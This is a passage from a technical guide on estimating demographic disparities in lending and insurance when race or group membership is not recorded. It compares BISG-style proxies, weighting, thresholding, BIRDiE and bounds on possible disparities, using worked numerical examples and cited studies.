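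The noise distorts percentages more in small places because each person makes up a larger share of the population. Suppose a block has 10 residents, 8 of them in group b, and the noise lowers that 8 to 6 without changing the total. Group b's share falls from 80% to 60%. In a tract of 4,000 people, the same change would move the share by only 0.05 percentage points. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* advises users to combine blocks into larger areas in most cases. However, this weakens the proxy, because people on the same block tend to be more alike than people in the same tract.

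The noise in the census data seems to do little harm to predictions of race. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that the noise shifted people on paper from racially mixed areas to more uniform ones. Yet predictions of individual voters' race, made by combining the census with a voter file, were as accurate with the noisy data as with the original.

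Future tables will have a different weakness because an order of June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, bans added noise from new statistics. The Census Bureau must instead protect privacy by publishing less detail or, as a last resort, by withholding figures. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that this can reduce what it publishes about small areas and small groups. Tables already published will not change, and the ACS will move to the new methods by 2029. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that noise is often the only way to release data as detailed as the ACS microdata. The result of an annual audit may change because the census table has become less detailed, even if the lender hasn't changed.

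Definitions also change between censuses. The number of people counted as multiracial rose from 9 million in 2010 to almost 34 million in 2020, largely because the Census Bureau changed how it asked about race and coded the answers. An auditor who combines the 2010 surname list with 2020 neighbourhood tables therefore mixes two definitions. Using the 2020 name lists avoids this problem for now, but a federal standard adopted in 2024 would create another mismatch, because it merges the questions on race and Hispanic origin and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category.

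### Checking the fit before using the data

The easiest check is to compare the lender's applicants with the public data on every variable the two datasets share, such as district and age. Ramineni and colleagues measure the gap in simulations with mismatched tables, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The result is only a warning sign. Under the weaker condition, a difference in the proxy's distribution may be harmless. A match may also be misleading. If the census counts equally many residents in the two districts, its distribution matches that of the lender's applicants exactly, even when group b's share of district 1 is wrong by 20 points. Other variables are often more informative than the proxy. If the applicants from district 1 earn far more than its residents, the auditor should doubt that applicants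 and residents have the same mix of groups.

The next step is to reweight the public data to resemble the applicants. Suppose 20% of district 1's residents have high incomes, and group b makes up 40% of those high earners and 90% of everyone else. That gives the 80% in the census. The lender's file shows that 60% of its applicants from the district are high earners. Reweighting by income gives group b a share of

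0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 60%

which is the correct figure. It works because, in this example, the group shares within each income band are the same for applicants and residents. The auditor has swapped one assumption for a more believable one.

Sometimes the auditor knows the overall mix of groups among applicants, perhaps from a survey. McCartan and colleagues recommend using that mix in BISG instead of the national one. A related method, raking, repeatedly adjusts a table until its totals match all the known totals. Neither method corrects every mismatch. In the lender's case, suppose the auditor knows that 400 of the 1,000 applicants belong to group b and rakes the census table to that total and to the 500 applicants in each district. The raked table puts 341 of the 400 in district 1, but the true number is 300, and the estimated disparity is 17.6 points, hardly better than 18. The error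 remains because raking preserves the strength of the link between group and district in the census, and the lender's applicants are less segregated than the residents.

The auditor should then test the estimated group shares on people whose group is known. Chasalow and colleagues did this with Florida's voter file, estimating race from surnames and block-level census data. When they assigned each voter to the most likely race, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. When they averaged the probabilities, they understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points. Across five racial categories, averaging the probabilities reduced the average error from 2.3 points to 1.0.

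Voters aren't loan applicants, so a test on loan applicants is better where possible. A bank that offers both car loans and mortgages could apply its method to its mortgage applicants, whose race it has mostly recorded, and compare the predicted racial shares with the real ones. Accurate shares would be reassuring about the census data, but they would not show that the lender treats people from the same district alike, which is a separate assumption.

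Finally, the auditor can vary the group shares and see when the conclusion changes. The table shows the results of varying the shares in district 1 while keeping group b at 20% of the applicants in district 2.

| Group b's share of applicants in district 1 | Estimated disparity | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18.0 points | 0.76 |
| 70% | 15.2 points | 0.79 |
| 60% | 12.5 points | 0.82 |
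| 50% | 9.9 points | 0.86 |
| 40% | 7.1 points | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The ratio reaches 0.8 when group b's share is about two-thirds. A decline of just two points a year in its share of residents since April 2020 would have brought it to about 67% by now, even if applicants matched residents perfectly. The auditor should also vary the shares in both districts together, because errors can add up. With 60% in district 1 and 30% in district 2, the disparity is 9.1 points.

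The direction of the estimate is much more reliable than its size. The estimate favours group a as long as group b makes up a larger share of the applicants in district 1 than in district 2. The census shares are 80% and 20%, so the applicant shares would have to differ enormously from them to reverse the direction.

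## Estimating one figure from proxies

An auditor who wants a single disparity figure first estimates each applicant's probability of belonging to each group, then combines those probabilities with the lender's decisions. For the lender with two districts, the probabilities come from the census, which gives an applicant from district 1 an 80% chance of belonging to group b. If the lender's file also has surnames, BISG can use them to make these probabilities more accurate.

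### How BISG combines surname and residence

BISG applies Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of some evidence given a group into the probability of the group given the evidence. For a racial group r, a surname s and a place of residence g:

P(r | s, g) = P(s, g | r) × P(r) / P(s, g)

The difficult term is P(s, g | r), the share of a racial group that has this surname and lives in this place. No public table gives it, because the Census Bureau publishes surnames by race only for the country as a whole. BISG gets around the gap by assuming that surname and residence are independent among people of the same race. The formula then simplifies to

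P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(r | g) / P(r)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The auditor works out the right-hand side for every group, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the 2010 make-up of one census tract in Autauga County, Alabama. The table applies these figures to an applicant who lives there. The national shares are rounded, and the surname shares are invented for illustration.

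| Group | Share of people with the surname | Share of the tract's adults | Share of US adults | Surname × tract ÷ US | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45% | 86% | 67% | 0.578 | 58% |
| Black | 50% | 10% | 12% | 0.417 | 42% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 2% | 14% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The applicant has a 42% chance of being Black, although only 10% of adults in the tract are, because the estimate depends mostly on the surname. The tract is weak evidence because its Black share is close to the national share of about 12%. An auditor who forgot to divide by the national share would get 11%, because the calculation would count the small size of the Black population twice.

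The independence assumption is only roughly true. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that people may live near relatives who share their surname. Even so, BISG predicts race fairly well. When McCartan and colleagues applied it to North Carolina voters, the most likely group matched the voter's self-reported race 76% of the time with county data and 80% with block data.

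Calibration matters more than this kind of accuracy for measuring disparities. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% probability of being Black are Black. An auditor who doesn't need to know any individual's race can use probabilities that are far from 0% or 100%, provided they are right on average.

### First names and name lists

BIFSG, the version in Colorado's draft insurance rules, also multiplies each group's result by P(f | r), the share of the group with first name f. If the Alabama applicant's first name is three times as common among Black people as among the other groups, the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 42% to 68%.

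Adding first names requires the further assumption that they are independent of surname and residence among people of the same race. Because parents choose them, first names tend to reflect income and education more than surnames do, and McCartan and colleagues warn that adding them can make the probabilities more precise but less well calibrated. They also objected that first-name data came from outside the census, which is less of a problem now that the Census Bureau has released its own list this year. In a test by Xin and colleagues on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, BIFSG still rated white as the most likely group for 32% of the voters who described themselves as Black.

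Both methods need a table of names by race, which few countries publish. ℓBISG, or list-powered BISG, replaces the table with lists of names typical of each group. Chasalow and colleagues used a language model to list 1,000 surnames for each of four groups in Florida. They found that a few hundred per group would have worked almost as well.

The lists can't supply probabilities by themselves, since they show neither how common a name is nor how many people outside the group share it. ℓBISG uses them to sort names into clusters, with unlisted names joining the listed names they resemble. It then compares where each cluster is common with where each group lives. Suppose that 26% of the applicants in district 1 and 14% in district 2 have a surname from a particular cluster. If x is the share of group b with such a name and y the share of group a, then

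0.8x + 0.2y = 26%

0.2x + 0.8y = 14%

The solution is x = 30% and y = 10%. By Bayes' rule, an applicant from district 1 with one of these names has a 92% probability of belonging to group b, up from 80%.

ℓBISG assumes that the surname cluster is equally common among members of a group wherever they live. BISG makes the stronger assumption that this is true of every individual surname. If Hispanic residents of one county have mostly Mexican surnames and those of another have mostly Cuban ones, BISG's assumption fails, but ℓBISG's can still hold if both kinds of surname are in the same cluster.

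In the Florida and North Carolina voter files, ℓBISG gave nearly the same disparity estimates as ordinary BISG. Chasalow and colleagues also used ℓBISG to predict religious sect in Lebanon and to tell Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 US census. They did not test it in Britain, but it could be useful there because ethnicity tables exist for small areas but not for surnames. If there are no figures on where the groups live, the method needs much stricter name lists, on which no name belongs to anyone from another group. Such lists can't be made for the English and the Irish, for example, because they share too many surnames.

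### Weighting and thresholding

With probabilities in hand, the auditor can combine them with the decisions in two common ways.

Thresholding assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and leaves out anyone who doesn't exceed it for any group. With a cut-off of 50%, everyone in district 1 counts as group b and everyone in district 2 as group a. The estimated approval rates are therefore those of the districts, 80% for group a and 50% for group b, a disparity of 30 percentage points. This cut-off puts 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the wrong group. A cut-off of 80% would leave out everyone, because no applicant's probability exceeds it.

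Weighting counts each applicant partly towards each group, as the agencies did in the Ally case. The estimated approval rate for group u is

Σ P(A = u | Z) × Ŷ / Σ P(A = u | Z)

where Z is the proxy and the sums run over all applicants. For the lender, this gives

Group a: (100 × 50% + 400 × 80%) / 500 = 74%

Group b: (400 × 50% + 100 × 80%) / 500 = 56%

The disparity is 18 points. (A third estimate, the slope from a regression of the decisions on the probabilities, becomes useful when the auditor knows the group of some applicants.)

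The two figures come from the same data, and the auditor can't tell from those data whether either is right. The table shows three lenders that each approve 50% of applicants in district 1 and 80% in district 2.

| Approval rates within each district | District 1 (a, b) | District 2 (a, b) | Both districts (a, b) | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a's is 25 points higher | 70%, 45% | 85%, 60% | 82%, 48% | 34 points |
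| Equal | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 74%, 56% | 18 points |
| Group b's is 25 points higher | 30%, 55% | 75%, 100% | 66%, 64% | 2 points |

For all three lenders, weighting gives a disparity of 18 points and thresholding gives 30. If group a's approval rate is d points higher in every district, the true disparity is 18 + 0.64d. Weighting is therefore right if d is zero, and thresholding is right only if d is 18.75.

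### When weighting gives the right answer

The weighted estimate is correct on average under conditional independence, meaning that the decision doesn't vary with the protected attribute among people with the same proxy values. For the lender, this requires that applicants from the same district have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. The overall disparity can still be large, because the groups live in different districts.

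Chen and colleagues derived the size of the error when the assumption fails. With a very large sample, the weighted rate for group u misses the true rate by

− E[Cov(1{A = u}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

Here 1{A = u} equals 1 for members of group u and 0 otherwise. The covariance measures how much membership and approval vary together among people with the same proxy values, and E averages it over those values. With two groups, the covariance in a district is group a's share times group b's share times the gap between their approval rates. For the first lender in the table, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.04, in both districts. Dividing by group a's share of all applicants, 0.5, gives 0.08. Weighting therefore puts group a's rate 8 points too low, at 74% instead of 82%, and group b's 8 points too high.

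A gap within a district doesn't have to come from discrimination. If group a's applicants have higher credit scores than their neighbours in group b, a lender that looks only at credit scores will approve more of them.

An algorithm gives identical decisions to people with identical inputs, which a human decision-maker may not do. Conditional independence therefore holds automatically if the proxy includes every input that the algorithm uses. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving real mortgage applicants simulated approvals that depended only on income. When they used income as the proxy, the weighted estimate was unbiased. Few real systems are that simple. A lender's model, for example, probably uses credit scores, and the auditor can't add credit score to the proxy without a public table that shows each group's share at every score.

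### Which way the errors go

The weighted estimate is too low if group a does better than group b among people with the same proxy values, and too high if group b does better. The error from thresholding is harder to predict because it has two sources, which can bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poorer one has the reverse. If a lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the true disparity is 40 percentage points. Thresholding gives 100, because it counts group b's successful applicants as group a and group a's unsuccessful applicants as group b. Weighting gives the correct figure of 40 in this case.

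Now suppose the lender approves group b more often than group a in both neighbourhoods, at 80% to 70% in the richer one and 30% to 20% in the poorer one. The true disparity falls to 10 points, while thresholding gives 46 and weighting gives 18.4. If the lender had instead favoured group a within each neighbourhood, that would have lowered the thresholded estimate, opposing the effect of the difference between neighbourhoods.

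Chen and colleagues tested thresholding and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The applicants' race was known, but the test estimated it from census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates between white and Black applicants and between white and Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated both gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian applicants, who live in more mixed areas, thresholding could err in either direction and weighting gave an estimate that was only slightly too low.

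Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew too. A high cut-off limits the comparison to people in the most segregated places, where incomes also differ most. A low cut-off isn't reliably better, since its smaller error came from two larger errors that partly cancelled out.

Other mortgage studies have found errors in both directions. According to the review by Xin and colleagues, two of them, including one that car lenders commissioned after the Ally case, found that BISG overstated racial gaps in regressions. Later work found that BISG understated gaps in loan approvals, and in one study the direction of the error depended on how the analyst used the probabilities.

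The car lenders' consultants found that even weighting overstated disparities, which seems to contradict the result for the 17 million mortgages. One possible reason is that the formula for the weighted estimate's error depends on the probabilities being correct. If applicants differ from residents, the probabilities will be wrong and the estimate can be too high. An auditor can't assume that weighting won't overstate a disparity unless the probabilities also fit the applicants.

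### BIRDiE: a different assumption about surnames

McCartan and colleagues replace conditional independence with an assumption they consider more believable in many settings. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), allows race to affect the outcome directly. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics.

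Weighting requires white and Black voters named Smith in the same area to be equally likely to register as Democrats, which is implausible. BIRDiE instead requires white voters named Smith to be as likely to do so as white voters named Thomas in the same area.

This assumption lets the auditor recover each group's rate from differences between surnames. Suppose that the 500 applicants in district 1 have surnames of two kinds. BISG gives the 400 people with the first kind a 90% probability of belonging to group b, and the lender approves 47.5% of them. For the other 100, the probability is 40%, and the lender approves 60%. If a and b stand for the two groups' approval rates in the district, then

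0.1a + 0.9b = 47.5%

0.6a + 0.4b = 60%

The only solution is a = 70% and b = 45%, a gap of 25 points. Weighting with the same probabilities gives 55% and 48.75%, a gap of about 6 points. If district 2 has rates of 85% and 60%, the lender's overall disparity is 34 points, almost twice the original weighted estimate.

Real data have thousands of surnames, and their equations never agree exactly. Solving them by ordinary regression can produce impossible answers, such as a negative approval rate. BIRDiE fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%, and its recommended version also uses data from other areas when estimating rates for areas with few people.

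McCartan and colleagues tested proxy estimation on a million North Carolina voters whose race was on file. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters.

| Method | Estimated gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 24.1 points | −30.5 |
| Thresholding (likeliest group) | 32.5 points | −22.1 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 points | −6.1 |

This is a large improvement, but party registration suits the method well because people don't choose a party based on their surname. A loan officer or recruiter, however, may react to a surname. In that case, BIRDiE's assumption fails, but weighting can still work if the name is all the decision-maker knows about the person's race.

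The assumption can also fail when the system never sees surnames. Within a broad category such as "Asian", surnames reveal national origin, which may correlate with income or credit history. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by likely origin and rerunning the model with that information. In North Carolina, this changed the estimated registration rates by only one percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. In an audit of a lender, this would be one of the few checks that don't require knowing anyone's race.

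BIRDiE can also estimate true positive rate disparity by comparing approval rates among creditworthy applicants. This requires that, among people of the same race in the same place, surnames be unrelated to creditworthiness as well.

### Using the decision as evidence of race

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods that improve the probabilities themselves. If a lender refuses Black applicants more often than their neighbours, a refusal is some evidence that an applicant is Black. The methods use this evidence, which BISG leaves out.

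Contextual BISG (cBISG) estimates the racial make-up of the people in each area who received each outcome, such as approved applicants in district 1. It starts with census counts, scaled down so that they don't outweigh the other data, and adds records of people whose race and outcome are both known. Suppose the scaled-down counts for district 1 are 10 people from group a and 40 from group b. If 14 of 50 approved applicants with known race there belong to group a, the estimate of group a's share of approvals is (10 + 14) / (50 + 50), or 24%, compared with 20% from the census alone. cBISG then adds surnames as BISG does, assuming that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to both outcome and residence.

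The other method, MICSG, trains a machine-learning model on cases where race is known. The model learns to predict race from the BISG probabilities, the outcome and other details such as income.

Under either method, the probabilities must be right on average among people who got the favourable decision, and separately among those who didn't. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call this mean consistency and prove that an unbiased estimate requires it. In the case where group a's approval rate is 25 points higher in each district, group a has 410 of the 650 approvals and 90 of the 350 refusals, so its approval rate is 410/500, or 82%. The census probabilities give it only 370 approvals, so the weighted estimate is 74%.

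In a test on about 1.46 million mortgage records from five eastern states, MICSG's estimates were closer than BISG's to the true approval rates of all four racial groups. On about 200,000 North Carolina voters, cBISG almost exactly matched the share of each racial group in each party. But the methods learned from records that included race, using 70% of the mortgage records and half of the voter records. An auditor who knew the race of 70% of applicants would have little need for a proxy. With a small or unrepresentative set of known cases, the results could be much worse, and the auditor could not check mean consistency for everyone else.

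### Regressions with estimated race

Regulators and insurers often want to know whether a gap remains after allowing for legitimate factors, so they run a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. When race isn't recorded, they may label each person with the most likely group and treat that label as the person's race. Xin and colleagues studied how this affects the results, partly motivated by Colorado's draft rules.

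They separate two effects. The first is mixing. Each label covers some people from other groups, so its estimated effect is a weighted average of the true effects of everyone who carries it. The lender shows how this works. Suppose the lender treats the groups alike within each district, so that the true approval rates are 74% and 56%. Thresholding labels 500 applicants as group a, of whom 400 really are. If the mislabelled people were typical of their own groups, the approval rates would be

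Labelled a: 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 56% = 70.4%

Labelled b: 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 74% = 59.6%

Mixing alone would thus shrink the disparity from 18 points to 10.8. But thresholding gives 30 because of the second effect, which is that the mislabelled people aren't typical. The members of group b whom it labels as group a all live in district 2, where the approval rate is 80%.

Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance. They matched each of the 1.85 million North Carolina voters to the average premium for a standard driver of the same age, sex and ZIP code. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, before any controls.

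| Group | With self-reported race | Mixing alone | With BIFSG labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |

Mixing pulled every gap towards zero, mainly because many of the people with minority labels were white. The second effect arose because BIFSG made more errors in ZIP codes whose racial make-up was unusual for the state, where premiums were also unusual. This pushed the gap for Black voters to 29% above its true value, while the other two gaps stayed too low.

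Regression didn't correct the error from the labels, even though it looks more rigorous than a simple comparison of averages. After controlling for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with labels, still about 30% too high.

The study's premiums are averages for a standard driver, so they leave out differences in driving record or credit that could matter for real customers. The study also tested only labels. Because ZIP code, age and sex fully determine these premiums, conditional independence holds by construction, and weighting by accurate probabilities based on all three would have given the right raw gaps. Xin and colleagues conclude that regulators should use regressions with proxy race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

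### When a single figure is defensible

A single figure is easiest to justify when the system uses few inputs and public tables report all of them together with the protected attribute. If an insurer sets prices by ZIP code, age and sex alone, the census gives the racial make-up of each combination, and the weighted estimate needs no assumption about how the system treats neighbours. The auditor still has to show that the insurer's customers resemble the residents counted in the census.

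A weighted estimate can also serve as a minimum. McCartan and colleagues prove, for two groups, that it understates the disparity if group a does better than group b at every value of the proxy. An auditor of the lender could then report a disparity of "at least 18 points". Evidence that group a does better at every value has to come from other data, such as records of the same bank's mortgage applicants, whose race is on file.

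BIRDiE is the better choice when the system doesn't use names and the auditor expects different outcomes for neighbours of different races. Thresholding is hard to defend as the main estimate. It beat weighting in the North Carolina party test, but nobody could have known that without the voters' recorded race.

Whichever estimate the auditor chooses, the report should state the method and any cut-off, the public tables used and their dates, and how many people were left out. A margin of error isn't enough, because it covers only sampling error. With hundreds of thousands of records, that margin can be tiny even when the assumption behind the figure is off by 20 points or more, as it was for North Carolina's voters.

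The auditor should therefore state the assumption for the specific case and show how the estimate changes if it fails. For the lender, the estimated disparity is 18 points if applicants from the same district have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The disparity is 24.4 points if group a's approval rate is 10 points higher than group b's within each district, and 11.6 points if it is 10 points lower. The disparate impact ratio is even more sensitive to the assumption. It is 0.76 on the weighted estimate, but would rise above four-fifths if group b's approval rate were six points higher than group a's within each district.

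## Computing every disparity the data allow

For the lender with two districts, weighting gave a disparity of 18 percentage points and thresholding gave 30. Each figure depends on an assumption that neither the lender's file nor the census can confirm. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on either assumption can compute every disparity that fits both sources. For this lender, they range from −10 to +70 points. The method comes from Kallus and colleagues, who tried it on mortgage and medical data.

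### When the data fix a single value

Kallus and colleagues prove that two separate datasets cannot identify the demographic disparity if some of the people in them have a proxy value z for which

0 < P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) < 1 and 0 < P(A = a | Z = z) < 1

For the lender, this means a district with both approvals and refusals, and with applicants from both groups. Both of its districts qualify.

The result holds because two applicants' decisions can be swapped without changing either dataset. If an approved applicant from group b and a refused applicant from group a in district 1 exchanged decisions, the lender's file would still show 250 approvals there, and the census table would stay the same. But group a's approval rate would be 0.2 percentage points higher and group b's 0.2 points lower, so the disparity would grow by 0.4 points. No calculation from the two datasets can distinguish the two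 situations. In a district with both groups and both decisions, a swap is always possible in at least one direction.

If each district has only one group or only one decision, no swap can change the disparity, so it is identifiable. This holds even if some districts have only one group and others have only one decision.

For true positive rate disparity, the proxy must determine either the person's group or both the decision and whether the person qualifies. The proof is harder in this case because a swap can also change the number of qualified people in each group.

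A strong enough assumption also produces a single value, as conditional independence did with the 18 points. Kallus and colleagues think conditional independence is often unrealistic, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that links race to a lender's decisions. BIRDiE's assumption about surnames also has to come from outside the data. Xin and colleagues see the proof as a reason to replace single figures with ranges.

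### The limits in one district

The range starts from what the auditor knows about each district. For district 1, that is the totals:

| District 1 | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 250 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 250 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The lender could have approved anywhere from none to all 100 people in group a, since it refused enough people to include the whole group. It approved at most 250 people in group b, the total number of approvals, and at least 150, because the group has 400 people and the lender refused only 250 overall.

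In general, if a district has n applicants, of whom r got approval and m belong to a given group, then

max(0, r + m − n) ≤ approved members of the group ≤ min(r, m)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The lower limit is above zero when the number of approvals plus the number of group members exceeds the number of applicants, because some members must then have been approved. For group b in district 1, the lower limit is 250 + 400 − 500 = 150.

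The same calculation for district 2, followed by adding up, gives the limits for each group:

| | Approvals in group a | Approvals in group b |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 0 to 100 | 150 to 250 |
| District 2 | 300 to 400 | 0 to 100 |
| Both districts | 300 to 500 | 150 to 350 |
| Approval rate | 60% to 100% | 30% to 70% |

### From the limits to a range of disparities

The disparity is lowest when group a's approval rate is 60% and group b's is 70%, which puts group a 10 points behind. It is highest when the rates are 100% and 30%, which puts group a 70 points ahead.

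Each pair of rates can occur together, because the total number of approvals is fixed and giving group a as few as possible gives group b as many as possible. The auditor can reach the values in between by moving approvals from one group to the other, one at a time. The bounds are therefore sharp, meaning that any narrower range would leave out a disparity that fits the data.

With any number of proxy values, the limits on the approval rate of group u are

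Lowest: E[max{0, P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) + P(A = u | Z) − 1}] / P(A = u)

Highest: E[min{P(Ŷ = 1 | Z), P(A = u | Z)}] / P(A = u)

where E averages over the applicants. The lowest disparity is group a's lowest rate minus group b's highest. The highest disparity is group a's highest rate minus group b's lowest.

The lender's disparate impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.17, so the auditor can't say whether it meets the four-fifths threshold. The district table still narrows the range of possible disparities. Without it, the auditor would know only that the lender approved 650 of 1,000 applicants and that each group had 500 applicants, and the disparity could be anywhere from −70 to +70 points.

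### What makes the range narrower

The formulas imply a simple rule for the width of the range. In each district, take the smallest of four shares: the approved, the refused, group a and group b. Then

Width = average of the smallest share × (1/P(A = a) + 1/P(A = b))

The smallest share is 20% in both of the lender's districts, and each group makes up half of all applicants, so the width is 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8, or 80 percentage points.

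The range therefore shrinks as the districts become more segregated. In the next table, group b's share of district 1 and group a's share of district 2 rise together, while the approval rates stay at 50% and 80%.

| Larger group's share of each district | Possible disparity |
|---|---|
| 80% | −10 to +70 points |
| 85% | 0 to 60 points |
| 90% | 10 to 50 points |
| 95% | 20 to 40 points |
| 100% | 30 points |

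With shares of 95% and 5%, group a's approval rate is between 75% and 85% and group b's is between 45% and 55%. The difference is between 20 and 40 percentage points, so if the census shares match those of the applicants, the auditor can report that group a is approved more often without assuming anything about how the lender treats people from the same district. The disparate impact ratio is between 0.53 and 0.73, which is below four-fifths across the whole range.

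The range also narrows when an applicant's district largely predicts the decision. Suppose the districts are split 80% to 20% as before, but the lender approves only 5% of applicants in district 1 and 95% in district 2. The smallest share is now 5% in each district, and the disparity must be between 50 and 70 percentage points.

Small groups make the range wider. If group b is 10% of the applicants in every district and the lender approves half of the applicants in each, the disparity could be anywhere from −56 to +56 points, because the lender could have approved everyone in group b or no one.

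Adding surnames may help less than an auditor hopes. In the BIRDiE example, two kinds of surnames led to an estimate of 70% for group a's approval rate in district 1. Without BIRDiE's assumption, that rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the lender's overall disparity anywhere from −2 to +70 points. The surnames raise the lower end by 8 points, and the rest of BIRDiE's precision comes from the assumption.

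### Comparing only qualified applicants

The same limits give a range for true positive rate disparity, provided the primary data show who qualifies. Suppose the auditor knew which of the lender's applicants would repay, including those it refused:

| | Approved, would repay | Refused, would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 225 | 75 | 200 |
| District 2 | 360 | 40 | 100 |

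Group a's rate is lowest if the group includes as few as possible of the creditworthy people the lender approved and as many as possible of the creditworthy people the lender refused. The group has at least zero creditworthy approvals in district 1 and 360 + 400 − 500 = 260 in district 2, and at most 75 + 40 = 115 creditworthy refusals. Its lowest possible rate is therefore 260 / (260 + 115), or 69%, and its highest is 100%. Group b's rate is between 52% and 100%.

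These extremes can occur together, so the true positive rate disparity is between −31 and +48 points. A real lender wouldn't know the figures for refused applicants, and without them the range would be at least as wide.

### More than two groups

With three or more groups, separate ranges for each pair can be misleading. Suppose a district has 50 white, 25 Black and 25 Asian applicants, and the lender approved 25 people. Those 25 could all be Black or all be Asian, but not both. The auditor needs the possible combinations of gaps, which form a region on a chart with the white–Black gap on one axis and the white–Asian gap on the other.

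For demographic disparity, Kallus and colleagues find the edges of this region with linear programmes. A linear programme finds the largest value a weighted sum of unknowns can take, given limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns. Here the unknowns are each group's share of the approved applicants and of the refused applicants at each proxy value. No share can be negative, the groups' shares must add up to 100%, and the shares among approved and refused applicants combined must match those in the public table. The auditor solves the problem for a series of combinations of gaps, and each solution marks one edge.

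True positive rates are harder because each one is a fraction with an unknown denominator, the number of qualified people in the group. If the auditor fixes that number at a trial value for every group, the problem becomes linear. The auditor repeats this over a grid of trial values and keeps the most extreme result. The boundary of the true region can curve inward, and this method fills in those parts, so its outline may include some combinations that couldn't occur.

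### Adding a smoothness assumption

An auditor who finds the range too wide can try to narrow it by adding an assumption weaker than conditional independence. Kallus and colleagues suggest smoothness, which means that the mix of groups among approved applicants is similar at similar proxy values, and likewise among refused applicants. If 30% of approved applicants with an income of $50,000 belong to group b, for example, the share at $51,000 shouldn't be 80%. The auditor has to choose how much the mix can differ between one proxy value and another. The auditor can't check that choice against the two datasets, so it has to rest on knowledge of the market.

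District is a poor proxy for illustrating the strengths of smoothness, but the lender example still shows how much depends on the auditor's choice. The table uses a limit on how much group a's share of approved applicants can differ between the two districts, and the same limit for refused applicants.

| Largest difference allowed | Possible disparity |
|---|---|
| No limit | −10 to +70 points |
| 65 points | 4 to 70 points |
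| 60 points | 18 to 70 points |
| 55 points | 32 to 62 points |
| 48 points | 51 points |

Lowering the limit by five points raises the bottom of the range by about 14 points. At a limit of 48 points only one disparity is possible, and below that no set of decisions fits the data. But the strictest limit that fits the data may still be wrong. If the lender treats applicants from the same district alike, group a makes up 20% of both the approved and the refused in district 1, and 80% of both in district 2. The difference between the districts is then 60 points, and the true disparity is 18. An auditor who allowed a difference of only 55 points would have excluded the true disparity.

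### Estimating the range from samples

So far the approval rates and group shares have been exact. In practice the auditor estimates at least some of them, which adds sampling error to both ends of the range.

With two districts, the estimates are simple proportions. With thousands of surnames or a continuous proxy such as income, the auditor needs statistical models to predict the approval rate and the group shares at each proxy value. If the auditor puts these predictions directly into the formulas, the models' errors carry over to the bounds, and there may be no reliable way to calculate a margin of error.

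Kallus and colleagues therefore add a correction, which makes the estimator "debiased". Suppose the model predicts an approval rate of 52% for a type of applicant whose actual rate is 50%. The correction compares the predictions with the real decisions and subtracts the two-point error wherever the approval rate affects the bound. A similar correction compares predicted group membership with the auxiliary data. The auditor also splits each dataset into parts and makes predictions for each part with models trained on the others, a technique called cross-fitting. Otherwise, a model that had partly memorised its training data would look more accurate than it is.

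With these steps, the estimated ends of the range are as accurate in large samples as if the auditor had known the true probabilities. The models' errors can shrink fairly slowly as the number of primary records grows. In a typical case, they have to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of that number, which many machine-learning methods can achieve.

The confidence interval extends beyond both ends of the estimated range. In large samples, a 95% interval covers the whole range of possible disparities at least 95% of the time. For the more segregated version of the lender, the range is 20 to 40 points. With 500 applicants per district, the margin at each end is about 5.6 points if the census shares are exact, so the interval is 14 to 46 points. With 100 times as many applicants, it would be 19.4 to 40.6. Adding more applicants would bring the interval closer to 20 to 40 points but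 would never make it narrower than that.

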